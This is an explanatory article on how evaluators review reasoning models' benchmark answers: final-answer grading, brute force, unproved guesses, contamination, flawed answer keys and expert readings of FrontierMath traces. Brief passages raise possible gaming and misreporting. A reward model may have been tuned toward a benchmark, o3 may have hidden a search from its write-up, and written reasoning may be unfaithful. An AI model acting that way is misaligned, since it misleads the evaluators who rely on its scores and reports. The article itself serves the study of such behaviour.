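# Sound reasoning, brute force and flawed benchmark questions: how evaluators review the work of reasoning models

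## What a right or wrong answer can mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers and outside evaluators use to test and compare language models. Each question comes with an answer key, which is a reference answer or, for programming tasks, a set of tests that the submitted code must pass. The score is the share of attempts that agree with the key. Many of the models that now take these tests are reasoning models, which are trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Older models could also reason in steps when prompted, but reasoning models do so by default. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) therefore asked only the other models to think step by step.

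The intermediate text is the model's chain of thought. The reasoning trace is the full record of one attempt, including the chain of thought, any code the model ran, the code's output and the answer. A trace can run to many pages, but most benchmarks use only its last line, a method called final-answer grading. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version for mathematics competitions. Evaluators prompt the model to put its final answer in a box. A program then extracts the answer, converts it into a symbolic expression and tests whether it equals the answer key. Each model attempts each question four times, and its score is the average.

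Checking only the final number against an answer key takes little work and needs no expert marker, but it ignores nearly everything else an examiner would want to see. A model may reach a correct number by argument, search or guessing, and a number that disagrees with the key may still be correct. The model's written reasoning, or trace, can help distinguish these cases to the extent that it reports what actually produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness.

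### Behind a pass

At best, a correct answer comes from sound reasoning, in which each step is justified and the steps together establish the answer. But Balunovic and colleagues warn that models may also reach correct answers through pattern recognition or brute-force enumeration. An old puzzle about a circle shows how relying on patterns can go wrong.

If every pair of n points on a circle is joined by a chord, the chords divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. For six points the maximum is 31, although the doubling pattern makes 32 the obvious guess.

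To see why, start with the undivided disc and draw the chords one at a time, with the points placed so that no three chords meet at a single spot inside. Each new chord adds one region, plus one more for every earlier chord that it crosses. The total is therefore 1, plus the number of chords, plus the number of crossings. There is one chord for every pair of points and one crossing for every set of four points (the two diagonals of the quadrilateral they form), which gives

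regions = 1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Five points give 1 + 10 + 5 = 16 and six give 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. The doubling is not quite an accident, either. The formula equals the sum of the first five entries in a row of Pascal's triangle. As long as the row has five entries or fewer, that is the whole row, and whole rows add up to powers of two. At six points the row has a sixth entry, a 1, and the formula leaves it out.

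Suppose a benchmark asks for the number of regions with five points. A model that derives the formula answers 16, and so does a model that sees 1, 2, 4, 8 and doubles once more. Final-answer grading gives both full credit. The second model has made an unproved extrapolation, which means it inferred a general answer from a pattern in a few cases without proof. Only a question about six or more points would distinguish them. Even careful counting can give a wrong answer. Someone who draws a regular hexagon with all its diagonals and counts the pieces of the disc will get 30, because three long diagonals meet at the centre and one region disappears. That count is correct for the drawing, but the question asked for the maximum over all drawings.

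Checking individual cases proves a claim only if the checks cover every case. The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, and testing those forty values proves it. The same tests do not prove that the expression is prime for every whole number n. That broader claim is false, because at n = 40 the expression equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Exhaustive search is therefore a sound way to reach an answer, provided that the list of cases is complete and the code is correct. It is also brute force, because it computes many cases instead of using an idea that makes this unnecessary. Whether that counts against the model depends on the question's purpose. MathArena includes problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming. Computation is the expected skill on these problems, and Balunovic and colleagues gave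 the models a Python and C++ interpreter with up to 20 runs per problem. If a question's author wanted to see whether the solver would find an elegant symmetry, the same search would still establish the answer, but the model would get credit without doing the work the question was meant to test.

Recall is harder to detect from a single attempt. If a model saw the question or its answer in training, which evaluators call contamination, a correct answer may show only that it remembers. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American competition for high-school students, and used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20% better on the 2024 edition than their 2025 scores and the human results would predict, and one did about 40% better. New questions do not fully solve the problem, since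 eight of the thirty AIME problems of 2025 closely resembled problems already online. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* compared scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with scores on newly written questions of matched difficulty. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new questions, but many of the strongest models showed little sign of memorisation.

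Some answers pass only because of how they are marked. A blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options has a one-in-four chance of being right. A faulty program can pass tests that check only part of what it has to do. If the answer key is wrong, a model can earn credit by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

### Behind a fail

A failed item often means that the model made an error. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports an audit in which physicists, most of them at Yale, examined rejected answers one by one. One question asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, numbers that arise in quantum field theory. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, but in each of four attempts it reported the sum of their reciprocals instead. This was a model error, though a marker who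 gave partial credit would have awarded some marks for the correct factors.

Other answers were rejected for reasons unrelated to physics. When asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P, the same model answered P/(3√6). The automatic checker gave this zero, although it equals the key's answer, (√6/18)P. A third kind of case is the defective item, a question whose wording, key or tests are wrong, so that a correct attempt can fail or a faulty one can pass. One question in the audit asked how long an electron took to fly from emission to detection and offered three possible times, but gave no distance or speed. The model replied that the information given did not determine the answer, while the key was 33 nanoseconds.

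A model may also give no answer because its chain of thought reached the provider's limit on response length. To catch such cases, Balunovic and colleagues built a review screen that flags suspiciously short outputs, and they considered running a model again through another provider if this happened often. The screen also flags attempts in which the correct answer appears in the trace but the program failed to extract it. As a second check, they used a model grader, a language model that judges whether two answers mean the same, and read the response themselves whenever the grader and the program disagreed.

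The importance of these other causes varies widely. Across four physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed 250 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol's answers had been rejected. They attributed 143 of the rejections to defective questions, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model. Of the 95 grader errors, 88 came from two benchmarks that use rule-based checkers. These labels involve judgment. Two reviewers examined 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. Still, no plausible resolution of the disputed cases would attribute most of the rejections to the model.

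### The arithmetic of defective items

A benchmark does not need to be in such poor condition for its defects to dominate the failures. It is enough that the model is good. Let r be the share of defective items, a the model's pass rate on sound items and g its pass rate on defective ones. Then

score = (1 − r)a + rg.

Failures come from two places. Defective items contribute r(1 − g) and sound items contribute (1 − r)(1 − a), so the chance that a failed item is defective is

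r(1 − g) / [r(1 − g) + (1 − r)(1 − a)].

If 100 of 1,000 questions are defective and models pass a tenth of those, then r = g = 0.1. The table shows three models of increasing strength under these assumptions.

| Pass rate on sound items (a) | Sound items failed | Defective items failed | Score | Share of failures that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 450 | 90 | 46% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 90 | 90 | 82% | 50% |
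| 0.99 | 9 | 90 | 90.1% | 91% |

Every row uses the same benchmark, on which a perfect model would score 91% because of the bad questions. Five in six of the weakest model's failures are on sound questions, so an evaluator who reads them will learn mostly about the model. For the strongest model, ten in eleven failures are on bad questions. The score also obscures most of the progress between the second row and the third, where failures on sound questions fall tenfold but the overall failure rate falls by less than half, from 18% to 9.9%.

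The formula is easier to reason with as odds. The odds that a failed item is defective are

[r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − g) / (1 − a)].

The first factor is fixed by the benchmark. The second grows without limit as a approaches 1, unless g rises along with it. If g equals a, defects are as common among the failures as in the whole benchmark. If g is larger than a, as with a lax test that nearly everything passes, a search through the failures will miss most of the defects because they are among the passes.

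Both r and g are hard to know, but some measurements exist. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that share for a leading mathematics benchmark, so a tenth is not an unreasonably high value for r. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates g directly from Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-written questions. On items whose question or key the team later revised, seven models scored between about 8% and 20% before the revision and between 43% and 52% after it. The first range is probably somewhat low as an estimate for all defective items, because the team found suspect items partly by looking for disagreement between models and the key.

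Easier material gives a higher g. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned 300 questions from SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems. One question mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer key gives 2. They removed 27 questions and corrected the keys of three more, a tenth of the sample in total. The average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so defects had caused 77% of the apparent errors. This implies that the models matched the key on roughly half of the defective questions. The share of errors due to defects was 48% on GSM8K and 5% on a set of high-school mathematics questions. The high-school share was low because the team found only two defective questions in 270 and the models still made plenty of real mistakes. Those models date from January 2025 or earlier. Today's models would fail fewer of the sound questions, so the shares would be higher.

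The effect is strongest on benchmarks that models have nearly solved. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists a top score of 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 198 difficult science questions, which leaves about seven failures. If four of the answer keys were wrong and the model's answers differed from all four, those errors would account for more than half of its failures. They could also decide a comparison between two models at this level.

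Evaluators can also use strong models' answers to find flawed questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) does this with a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each question's properties from all the right and wrong answers. One of those properties is a ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key. Stronger models match the key more often when a question is hard but sound, and less often when it is mislabelled, so mislabelled questions get a lower fitted ceiling. With 114 models and seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions were mislabelled, according to a consensus of language models rather than human experts.

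The method also revealed that g was oddly high for one reward model (a model that scores the outputs of other models). It agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Contamination or tuning aimed at the benchmark could produce that pattern, but Land and Bikel could not tell which from the answers alone.

All this makes it easy to misread an audit. Reviewers have limited time, so they tend to check the questions that models got wrong, and the defect rate among those questions is not the rate for the whole benchmark. *MMGist* (2026) reports that all twelve models tested failed 695 of 23,250 questions about images, and that a manual check found 27.8% of the 695 to be defective. That is about 193 questions, or 0.8% of the collection. The true overall rate is at least that and could be higher, since nobody checked the other 22,555 questions in the same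 way, but nothing here suggests that it is anywhere near 28%.

A question that a model fails repeatedly is more likely to be defective than one it fails once. For the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues sent for review only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in every one of up to five attempts, and 86 of them were defective. If attempts were independent, a model that solves a sound question 70% of the time would fail it five times in a row about once in 400. Attempts by one model are not independent, so the real filter lets through more sound questions than that. If the answer key is wrong, the model will nearly always be marked wrong on all five attempts. Across all four benchmarks, the 143 defective questions make up 57% of the questions whose answers were rejected, but 28% of the 502 that the model attempted. The 28% is a minimum, because no one reviewed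 the 252 accepted answers.

An answer can be accepted even when the question is defective. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory, the same team reviewed every question regardless of the model's answer and found 30 defective. GPT-5.6-Sol had scored 61% on the original version. Even if it had solved the 20 sound questions every time, it must have matched the key on more than a third of its attempts at the defective ones. An audit of failures alone can miss such questions, for instance when the model happens to guess an assumption that the author forgot to state. Vendrow and colleagues call their own counts lower bounds for the same reason. They inspected a question only if at least one model got it wrong, so they would miss an ambiguous question that every model read the same way as its author.

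## Mathematicians read o3-mini's reasoning on FrontierMath

To learn how a model reached an accepted answer, an evaluator can ask someone who knows the subject to read the reasoning trace. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, had fourteen mathematicians read 29 traces from o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model set to reason at length. The traces came from the model's attempts at FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of advanced mathematics. Thirteen of those attempts reached the correct answer.

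### How FrontierMath accepts an answer

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of hundreds of problems from more than 60 mathematicians. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a script could check: an exact integer, a matrix, or a symbolic expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. One sample problem is to find a polynomial of degree 19 with a prescribed structure.

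Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the current rules. A model may write and run Python code while it works, then submits a short function that must return the answer within 30 seconds. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. The model is prompted to explain its reasoning before submitting, but the explanation doesn't affect the score. An audit for errors led to a new version of the benchmark in June 2026, with 338 problems. Tiers 1 to 3 have 295 problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate work to early-career research, and Tier 4 has 43 harder ones. All but twelve of the problems are private.

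Besiroglu and colleagues wanted the problems to be "guessproof", meaning that a solver who skipped the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of being right. Most answers are therefore large numbers or complicated objects, and reviewers looked for shortcuts before accepting a problem. This works well against blind guessing. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) counts a problem as solved if any model got it right on any of more than a hundred runs, which it can do because luck contributes almost nothing.

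A large answer is much weaker protection against someone who guesses a formula. If the circle puzzle asks for the maximum number of regions with 100 points, the answer is 3,926,176, which nobody would hit by chance. But someone who counts the regions for one to seven points may notice that a polynomial of degree four fits all seven counts. Putting n = 100 into that polynomial gives the same number. The checking script would accept it, even though the solver has proved nothing about 100 points.

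It is hard for an outsider to know how many FrontierMath problems can be attacked like this. In a comment on the essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, one problem contributor wrote that the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are. This contributor had treated resistance to guessing as a critical constraint, while the mathematician Daniel Litt, who also wrote problems, had said he did not fully internalise the requirement.

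### What the fourteen readers found

The mathematicians rated how well the model brought in relevant results from the literature and how closely its reasoning resembled a human mathematician's. They also judged whether the model had solved the problem as intended when its answer was correct, and how close it had come when its answer was wrong. Many added comments, which are often more informative than the ratings.

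The mathematicians agreed that the model was knowledgeable. They gave it at least 3 out of 5 for invoking relevant results on about 66% of the traces, even though some authors had disguised which techniques their problems needed. One reader said that general knowledge and understanding of the question were not the bottleneck. The model was less rigorous in how it used its knowledge. Another reader called it a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" that ran quick experiments to understand a problem, while a different reader found its wording imprecise and its treatment of some special cases too loose for a mathematical paper.

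In one trace the model arrived at a conjecture by informal reasoning of this kind. The conjecture was correct, and the intended solution would have included a proof of it. The model applied it without attempting a proof and computed the right answer, so the script received the same value that a complete argument would have produced. As with the polynomial above, the model got the right answer from a correct but unproved guess. Epoch AI could not print the conjecture because the problem is private.

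Epoch AI calls this "cheesing", a term from video games for winning by a trick that takes little skill. It happened in a substantial minority of the thirteen correct attempts, while more than half received the top rating, which meant no cheesing at all.

The study describes cheesing in two ways. In the text, it means that a model essentially guesses an answer without going through all the intended reasoning. The chart's caption is broader: "not solving the problem as intended". A valid argument that the problem's author had not thought of would count as cheesing only under the broader description. The conjecture case fits both descriptions, but later models produced cases that fit only one.

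The trace alone cannot show whether the model skipped the proof because it could not find one or because a proof would have earned nothing. Epoch AI doubted that laziness was the whole explanation, since the model readily did tedious computation and wrote code. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), reports trying o3-mini-high on competition problems that demand proofs and failing to get it to solve a single recent IMO problem. The model also kept getting the final answer wrong on an easier question about a grasshopper jumping along the number line, which five Hungarian pupils in the eighth and ninth grades had solved. Those tests used the ordinary chat version with much less reasoning time, so they are not a clean comparison, but they make inability a likely part of the explanation.

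Of the sixteen wrong attempts, only around 18%, about three, were very close to correct. In one, on a problem about partitions (ways of writing a whole number as a sum), the model needed only to add up a series of values it could already compute, and the problem's author was still impressed. More often the model tried a few of its usual ideas and then got no further. One reader compared it to a keen graduate student who has read a great deal and can drop many names, but has not absorbed the material well enough to extend it.

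Around 75% of the traces contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. Sometimes the model wrote "(…)" where it could not recall part of a formula, and it tried to fetch pages from web addresses that did not exist. These errors did not always lead to a wrong answer. If 22 of the 29 traces contained hallucinations, at least six of the thirteen correct answers came from those traces, since only seven traces had none. Elliot Glazer, then the lead mathematician on FrontierMath, observed that with OpenAI's long reasoning times the model was often good at catching its own mistakes. Because the model may drop a false formula later in its chain of thought, a count of traces with errors does not show how many of the errors affected the answer.

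### How much weight the ratings can bear

Thirteen correct answers are too few to estimate a rate of cheesing. If the readers had found cheesing in four of them, for example, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from 9% to 61%. That calculation also assumes a random sample, which this probably was not.

OpenAI ran the attempts itself, on a subset of FrontierMath and with its own scaffold (the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and limits). It then gave Epoch AI some of the raw traces, which outsiders can rarely see, but not the code. The study does not explain how the 29 traces were selected. Their success rate was 45%, whereas OpenAI had reported 32% for o3-mini-high with a Python tool, and Epoch AI's own test of the public model gave 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible reasons for such gaps between its results and OpenAI's: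 a stronger scaffold, more computation, or a different set of problems (180 against 290). Whatever the reason, the readers were probably looking at a stronger system than the public could use.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the solutions, so it was not a neutral supplier of the traces. But if it had wanted a showcase, it would not have sent sixteen failures, or a trace in which the model repeatedly gives a final answer, questions it and redoes the arithmetic.

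The rating scales are another weak point. One mathematician might give a 3 for invoking the literature where a colleague would give a 4, and the study reports no measure of agreement between readers. Ratings of how human the reasoning seemed varied widely. Reviewers in the physics audit often disagreed too, even though they were judging something narrower. The readers of o3-mini's reasoning had no human working notes to compare it with, and Epoch AI concedes that mathematicians might also look fairly neurotic if someone could read all their thoughts.

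Some readers were assessing attempts at problems they had written themselves. An author knows what work the problem was meant to require, which helps in judging cheesing, but may be slower to appreciate a different approach.

Finally, Epoch AI acknowledged that the written reasoning might not be faithful but did not look into it. The count of cheesing could therefore be too low, if the model wrote out a respectable argument for an answer it had already guessed, or too high, if it had a good reason for a step and left it out.

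### Which observations lasted

The study is badly out of date as evidence about current models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, according to a Chinese news report from September, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). The old readings are still useful because mathematicians went on commenting on newer models' work, and comparing the two shows which habits disappeared.

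Two substantial later assessments were Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, which xAI paid for, and *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google paid for. Both appeared in 2025, and Epoch AI kept editorial control. For each model, two professional mathematicians tried it on problems they chose, and Epoch AI staff examined its solutions to selected competition problems. These assessments were less structured than the o3-mini study and did not include numerical ratings of reasoning traces. The evaluators worked mainly from what the models showed users, because Deep Think's chain of thought was hidden and Grok 4's web version displayed a summary.

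Later models kept guessing formulas. One public FrontierMath sample problem is about stack-sorting, a simple procedure for rearranging a list, and the solver needs a formula from a 2020 paper by Colin Defant. Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula, though in the printed example it credited the wrong paper. When it tried to derive the formula instead, it succeeded only by calculating the quantity for small values of n and extrapolating. The private problems are supposed to resist this strategy better, but Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, from January 2026, reports that the combinatorialist Jay Pantone found numerical shortcuts he had not intended in the solutions to two of his private problems. He still considered both solutions valid, so they count as cheesing only in the broader sense.

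The same post shows how this habit can lead a model to a wrong answer. Another author thought that models were failing his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. When he met the problem in his own research, he had to attempt a proof, and doing so revealed that the truth was more subtle. A model gets full credit if its unproved assumption holds and none if it fails, though the reasoning may be equally careless either way.

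Grok 4 and Deep Think also reached a correct answer by an argument that was plainly wrong. A problem from the 2024 IMO puts a snail called Turbo on a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Each row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column holds more than one. Turbo has to cross from the first row to the last, and returns to the start whenever he meets a monster. He needs three attempts to be certain of success, which is surprisingly few. Deep Think gave this answer in four of ten tries and Grok 4 in several of ten. Both proposed using the first two attempts on two neighbouring columns. Grok 4 then had Turbo zigzag between the monsters in those columns on the third attempt, while Deep Think argued abstractly that some third attempt must succeed, without describing it. If the two monsters are diagonally adjacent, the third attempt may fail. The solution had been public for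 some time, so the models may have remembered the number three without the strategy.

Later models also wrote loose proofs. Bartosz Naskręcki, one of the mathematicians who tested Grok 4, said its justifications were often "full of gaps" and warned that it could produce convincing but wrong proofs. In January 2026 the number theorist Ken Ono reviewed a GPT-5.2 solution to his Tier 4 problem generally favourably, but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour.

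False references varied more from model to model. Paata Ivanisvili gave Deep Think eight research problems, and on six of them it cited work that did not exist or did not contain the stated result. He found GPT-5 Pro substantially better on the same problems. Grok 4's testers praised its literature searches, which found obscure but correct sources.

The breadth of knowledge that impressed o3-mini's readers became even more important. When mathematicians submitted problems for Tiers 1 to 3, they rated how much background, precision and creativity each one required. Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background (a correlation of −0.22) and precision (−0.24), but the link with creativity was weaker (−0.09) and may be due to chance. All three correlations are small, and the largest accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Epoch AI suggests that knowledge can substitute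 for creativity, because a solver who has seen a technique does not have to invent it. One contributor believed that the formula behind his problem appeared nowhere in the literature, but a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a similar case from 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that made much of the intended work unnecessary. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. The benchmark's rules let models look up papers, and using a published theorem is normal in mathematics. It is hard to call this a guess, but the model skipped much of what the author had meant to test.

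The verdict that models lack creativity has aged least well, and it was never quite uniform. Grok 4 did fit the description. One competition problem rotates the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° about the origin and asks where the two curves meet in the fourth quadrant. Like other models at the time, Grok 4 wrote down the equation of the rotated curve, substituted and solved

3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0.

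A quicker solution uses the parabola's symmetry, which gives the rotation the same effect as a reflection in the line y = −√3x. Points on the line of reflection do not move, so the curves meet where the parabola crosses it. This gives x² + √3x − 4 = 0, which is one factor of the quartic. Grok 4's method is sound but longer. A few months later, Deep Think took a more conceptual approach to the same problem, using the fact that rotation preserves distance from the origin.

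Progress was not steady, however. Deep Think failed to solve a problem that the mathematician Dan Romik thought required creative leaps, though the much older o3-mini had solved it, to his amazement.

By September 2026, Pantone's third Tier 4 problem was the only one in the tier that no model had solved. GPT-6 Astra then solved it. According to henry, Pantone said that earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas this solution was quite close to his own.

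## Search or insight: brainteasers, olympiad problems and ARC-AGI

Pantone could tell a numerical shortcut from an argument like his own because he had written the problems. To make the same distinction across hundreds of puzzles, evaluators need an explicit definition and a grader that works faster than a person. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3 as the grader.

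### Brute force on brainteasers

Han and colleagues collected the 250 mathematics puzzles and 250 logic puzzles that users of the website Braingle had rated hardest. Students from a college mathematics club then removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 242 mathematics puzzles and 236 logic puzzles. In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain sum, they would have equal amounts. If Sandy gave Sue the same sum instead, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount.

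The first two conditions imply that Sue has 7k dollars and Sandy 5k, for some whole number k. In its first attempt o3 got this far, then wrote only that a direct check gives $538,461 for Sue and $384,615 for Sandy. Han and colleagues take this to mean that it tried all the possible values, of which there are 142,857. When they told o3 to avoid brute force, it used algebra instead. Suppose Sue's amount has n digits, the first digit is d, and the other digits form the number R. Then

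65R = d(5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7).

The bracket is never a multiple of 5, so d must be 5, and six is the only number of digits within the limit that makes R a whole number. Both methods reach the right answer. The search would also be sound if it covered every k, but o3's first solution doesn't show that it did.

Han and colleagues define brute force as a simple, exhaustive search that tries possibilities until one works. Typical signs are code, guess-and-check and calculations that no person could feasibly do. A creative solution uses an insight to make the problem smaller. The grader saw each model's solution, the human solution posted on Braingle and some labelled examples, and replied 1 for brute force or 0 for anything else.

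The study tested seven models: o3 itself, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and three smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Each model worked with a plain prompt, with a strict prompt, with a hint, and with both the strict prompt and the hint. The strict prompt included a warning that solutions with brute force, unnecessary code or an unjustified step would earn no credit. The table gives the percentage of solutions that the grader labelled brute force.

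| Solver | Mathematics, plain prompt | Mathematics, strict prompt and hint | Logic, plain prompt | Logic, strict prompt and hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 36.4 | 35.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 37.6 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 33.6 | 32.4 | 30.4 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.8 | 35.6 | 38.8 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20.0 | 14.4 | 16.5 | 12.8 |
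| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.1 | 17.4 | 21.2 | 17.8 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13.0 | 6.9 | 17.9 | 6.0 |
| Posted human solutions | 13.2 | – | 10.0 | – |

Most of these figures are multiples of 0.4, so they seem to cover all 250 puzzles in each set, including the ones the students had removed. On mathematics, o3 with a plain prompt has about the same rate as the people who posted the solutions. This comparison slightly favors the people, because they don't post their failed guesses.

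Han and colleagues conclude that brute force declines as models become larger and more capable. The results in the table track capability more closely than size. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3's base model to reason, so the two are equally large, yet V3's brute-force rate is more than twice R1's on both sets. Some of that gap may come from what the grader could see. R1 often printed little more than its answer, and OpenAI does not release o3's full chain of thought. The grader would count a solution as creative if the model used brute force in its hidden reasoning and then wrote up a neat derivation.

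The labels are also rather subjective. Han and colleagues checked o3's correctness grades for 20 solutions per model and found no mistakes, but creativity is much less clearly defined than correctness. When o3 split the human solutions to the hardest mathematics puzzles into steps, it labelled an average of 2.1 steps per solution as creative, while R1 labelled 3.9 on the same set.

Many solutions combine search and insight. One puzzle asks for an arrangement of the digits 1, 1, 3, 3, 7, 7, 9 and 9 in which every pair of neighbouring digits forms a prime in either direction and the whole number is also prime. There are 2,520 arrangements, but a 9 can only stand next to a 7, which leaves nine candidates to test for primality. The posted solution takes this approach but misses two of the nine, which o3 supplied when it split the solution into steps.

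The strict prompt alone cut o3's brute-force rate on mathematics from 13.0% to 6.3%, while its accuracy stayed at 79.6%. Either o3 could usually find an insight when it had to, or it left the search out of its written solution. The smaller models hardly responded to prompting, and the smallest used more brute force on logic with the strict prompt and hint than without them. This difference between models may explain why Han and colleagues write in one place that prompting has a strong influence and in another that discouraging brute force had minimal impact.

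Hints helped most models get more answers right. With a hint added to the plain prompt, o3's accuracy on mathematics rose from 79.6% to 82.8% and R1's from 66.8% to 72.4%, though the smallest model's fell slightly. (For o3 with both the hint and the strict prompt, the study reports 81.2% in its table but 88.8% in its text.) To test rewording, Han and colleagues had o3 turn 30 hard story puzzles into concise competition problems. They repaired six that had lost a detail, then gave all 30 to three models, each of which solved slightly more than it had with the original wording. They measured only correctness in this test, so it doesn't show whether rewording reduces brute force.

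### The 2025 olympiad

When a brainteaser has a posted answer, a model can reach it through a search that nobody sees. This is harder at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because contestants must write proofs. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved the same five of its six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reviews the solutions problem by problem and finds that the five required little creativity. Its difficulty ratings come from Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale where 5 is very easy and 50 is "brutal".

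Problem 2, in geometry (rated 20), took long, laborious work for both people and the models. Problem 4 (15) required a fair amount of casework. The obvious approach worked for problem 5 (15) and, more surprisingly, for problem 3 (25), the hardest of the five. Problem 3 concerns functions f on the positive whole numbers such that f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b. Setting a = b = n immediately shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. Trying prime numbers next reveals most of the remaining structure, and the models took this approach with minor variations.

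Problem 1 (5) was the easiest for people but perhaps the most revealing about the models. In it, n lines together cover a triangular array of points with n points on each side, and the question is how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The key insight is that when n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line leaves the same problem for a smaller triangle, so only n = 3 needs checking. Chen's reference solution makes this reduction in a sentence, while the models proved it with paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI attributes this to poor spatial intuition. Such a proof involves no search and has no gaps, but it uses a lot of calculation in place of an insight.

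None of this worked on Problem 6 (50). It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 × 2,025 grid so that exactly one square in every row and every column stays uncovered. For grids of side 1, 2 and 3, the minimum is 0, 2 and 4 tiles, which suggests the formula 2n − 2 and an answer of 4,048. But a grid of side 4 needs only five tiles: a 2 × 2 square in the middle and four dominoes arranged around it like a pinwheel. The correct answer for side 2,025 is 2,112. Extrapolating from the smallest cases therefore gives a wrong answer, and even someone who spots the right pattern still has to prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. Epoch AI infers that no language model found even the number, since none received the partial credit available for a construction that achieves it. An OpenAI researcher said that the company's model at least knew it did not have the answer.

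One analyst, who had the solutions at hand, judged five problems to be routine by human standards. None of the publicly available models that MathArena tested solved problem 1, although one of them solved problem 3.

### ARC-AGI and program search

ARC-AGI's questions are designed to resist brute force. François Chollet introduced the benchmark in 2019 as a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each task usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

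A program can solve some of these tasks without understanding them. A competitor known as icecuber won the first competition, in 2020. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) explains that icecuber's program applied simple functions to pieces of the input grid, then more functions to the results, until some combination reproduced the training outputs. It solved 20% of the hidden tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that 49% of the hidden tasks were solved by at least one of that year's entries, most of which used some form of brute-force program search. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) uses this pooled figure to state that such methods could have reached 49% as early as 2020, though no single entry came close.

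ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, was meant to be harder to solve by brute-force search. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the designers removed or redesigned the evaluation tasks most open to brute force. New tasks combine several rules, or make one step depend on the result of the last. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that matches it. Longer rules take more computation to find. With 100 basic functions, there are a million possible three-step programs and a trillion six-step ones. Even so, each task in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two members of the public.

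Icecuber's program fell from 17.0% on the first version of ARC-AGI to 1.6% on the second. That alone does not show that the redesign hurt brute force in particular, because other systems' scores fell proportionally more. The winners of the 2024 prize went from 56.0% to 2.5%, and o3 went from 53.0% to 3.0%. Chollet and colleagues also treat any score below 5% as mostly noise.

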